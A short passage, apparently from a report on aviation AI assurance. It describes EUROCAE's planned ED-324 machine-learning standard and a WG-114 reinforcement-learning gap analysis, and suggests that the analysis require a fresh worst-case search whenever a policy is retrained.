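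The standards body EUROCAE is preparing ED-324, a general standard for machine learning in aircraft, targeted for 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page also lists a separate analysis of the standard's gaps on reinforcement learning, due by 30 June 2027. That analysis would be a natural place to require a new worst-case search whenever developers retrain a policy with a stronger algorithm or a different reward.
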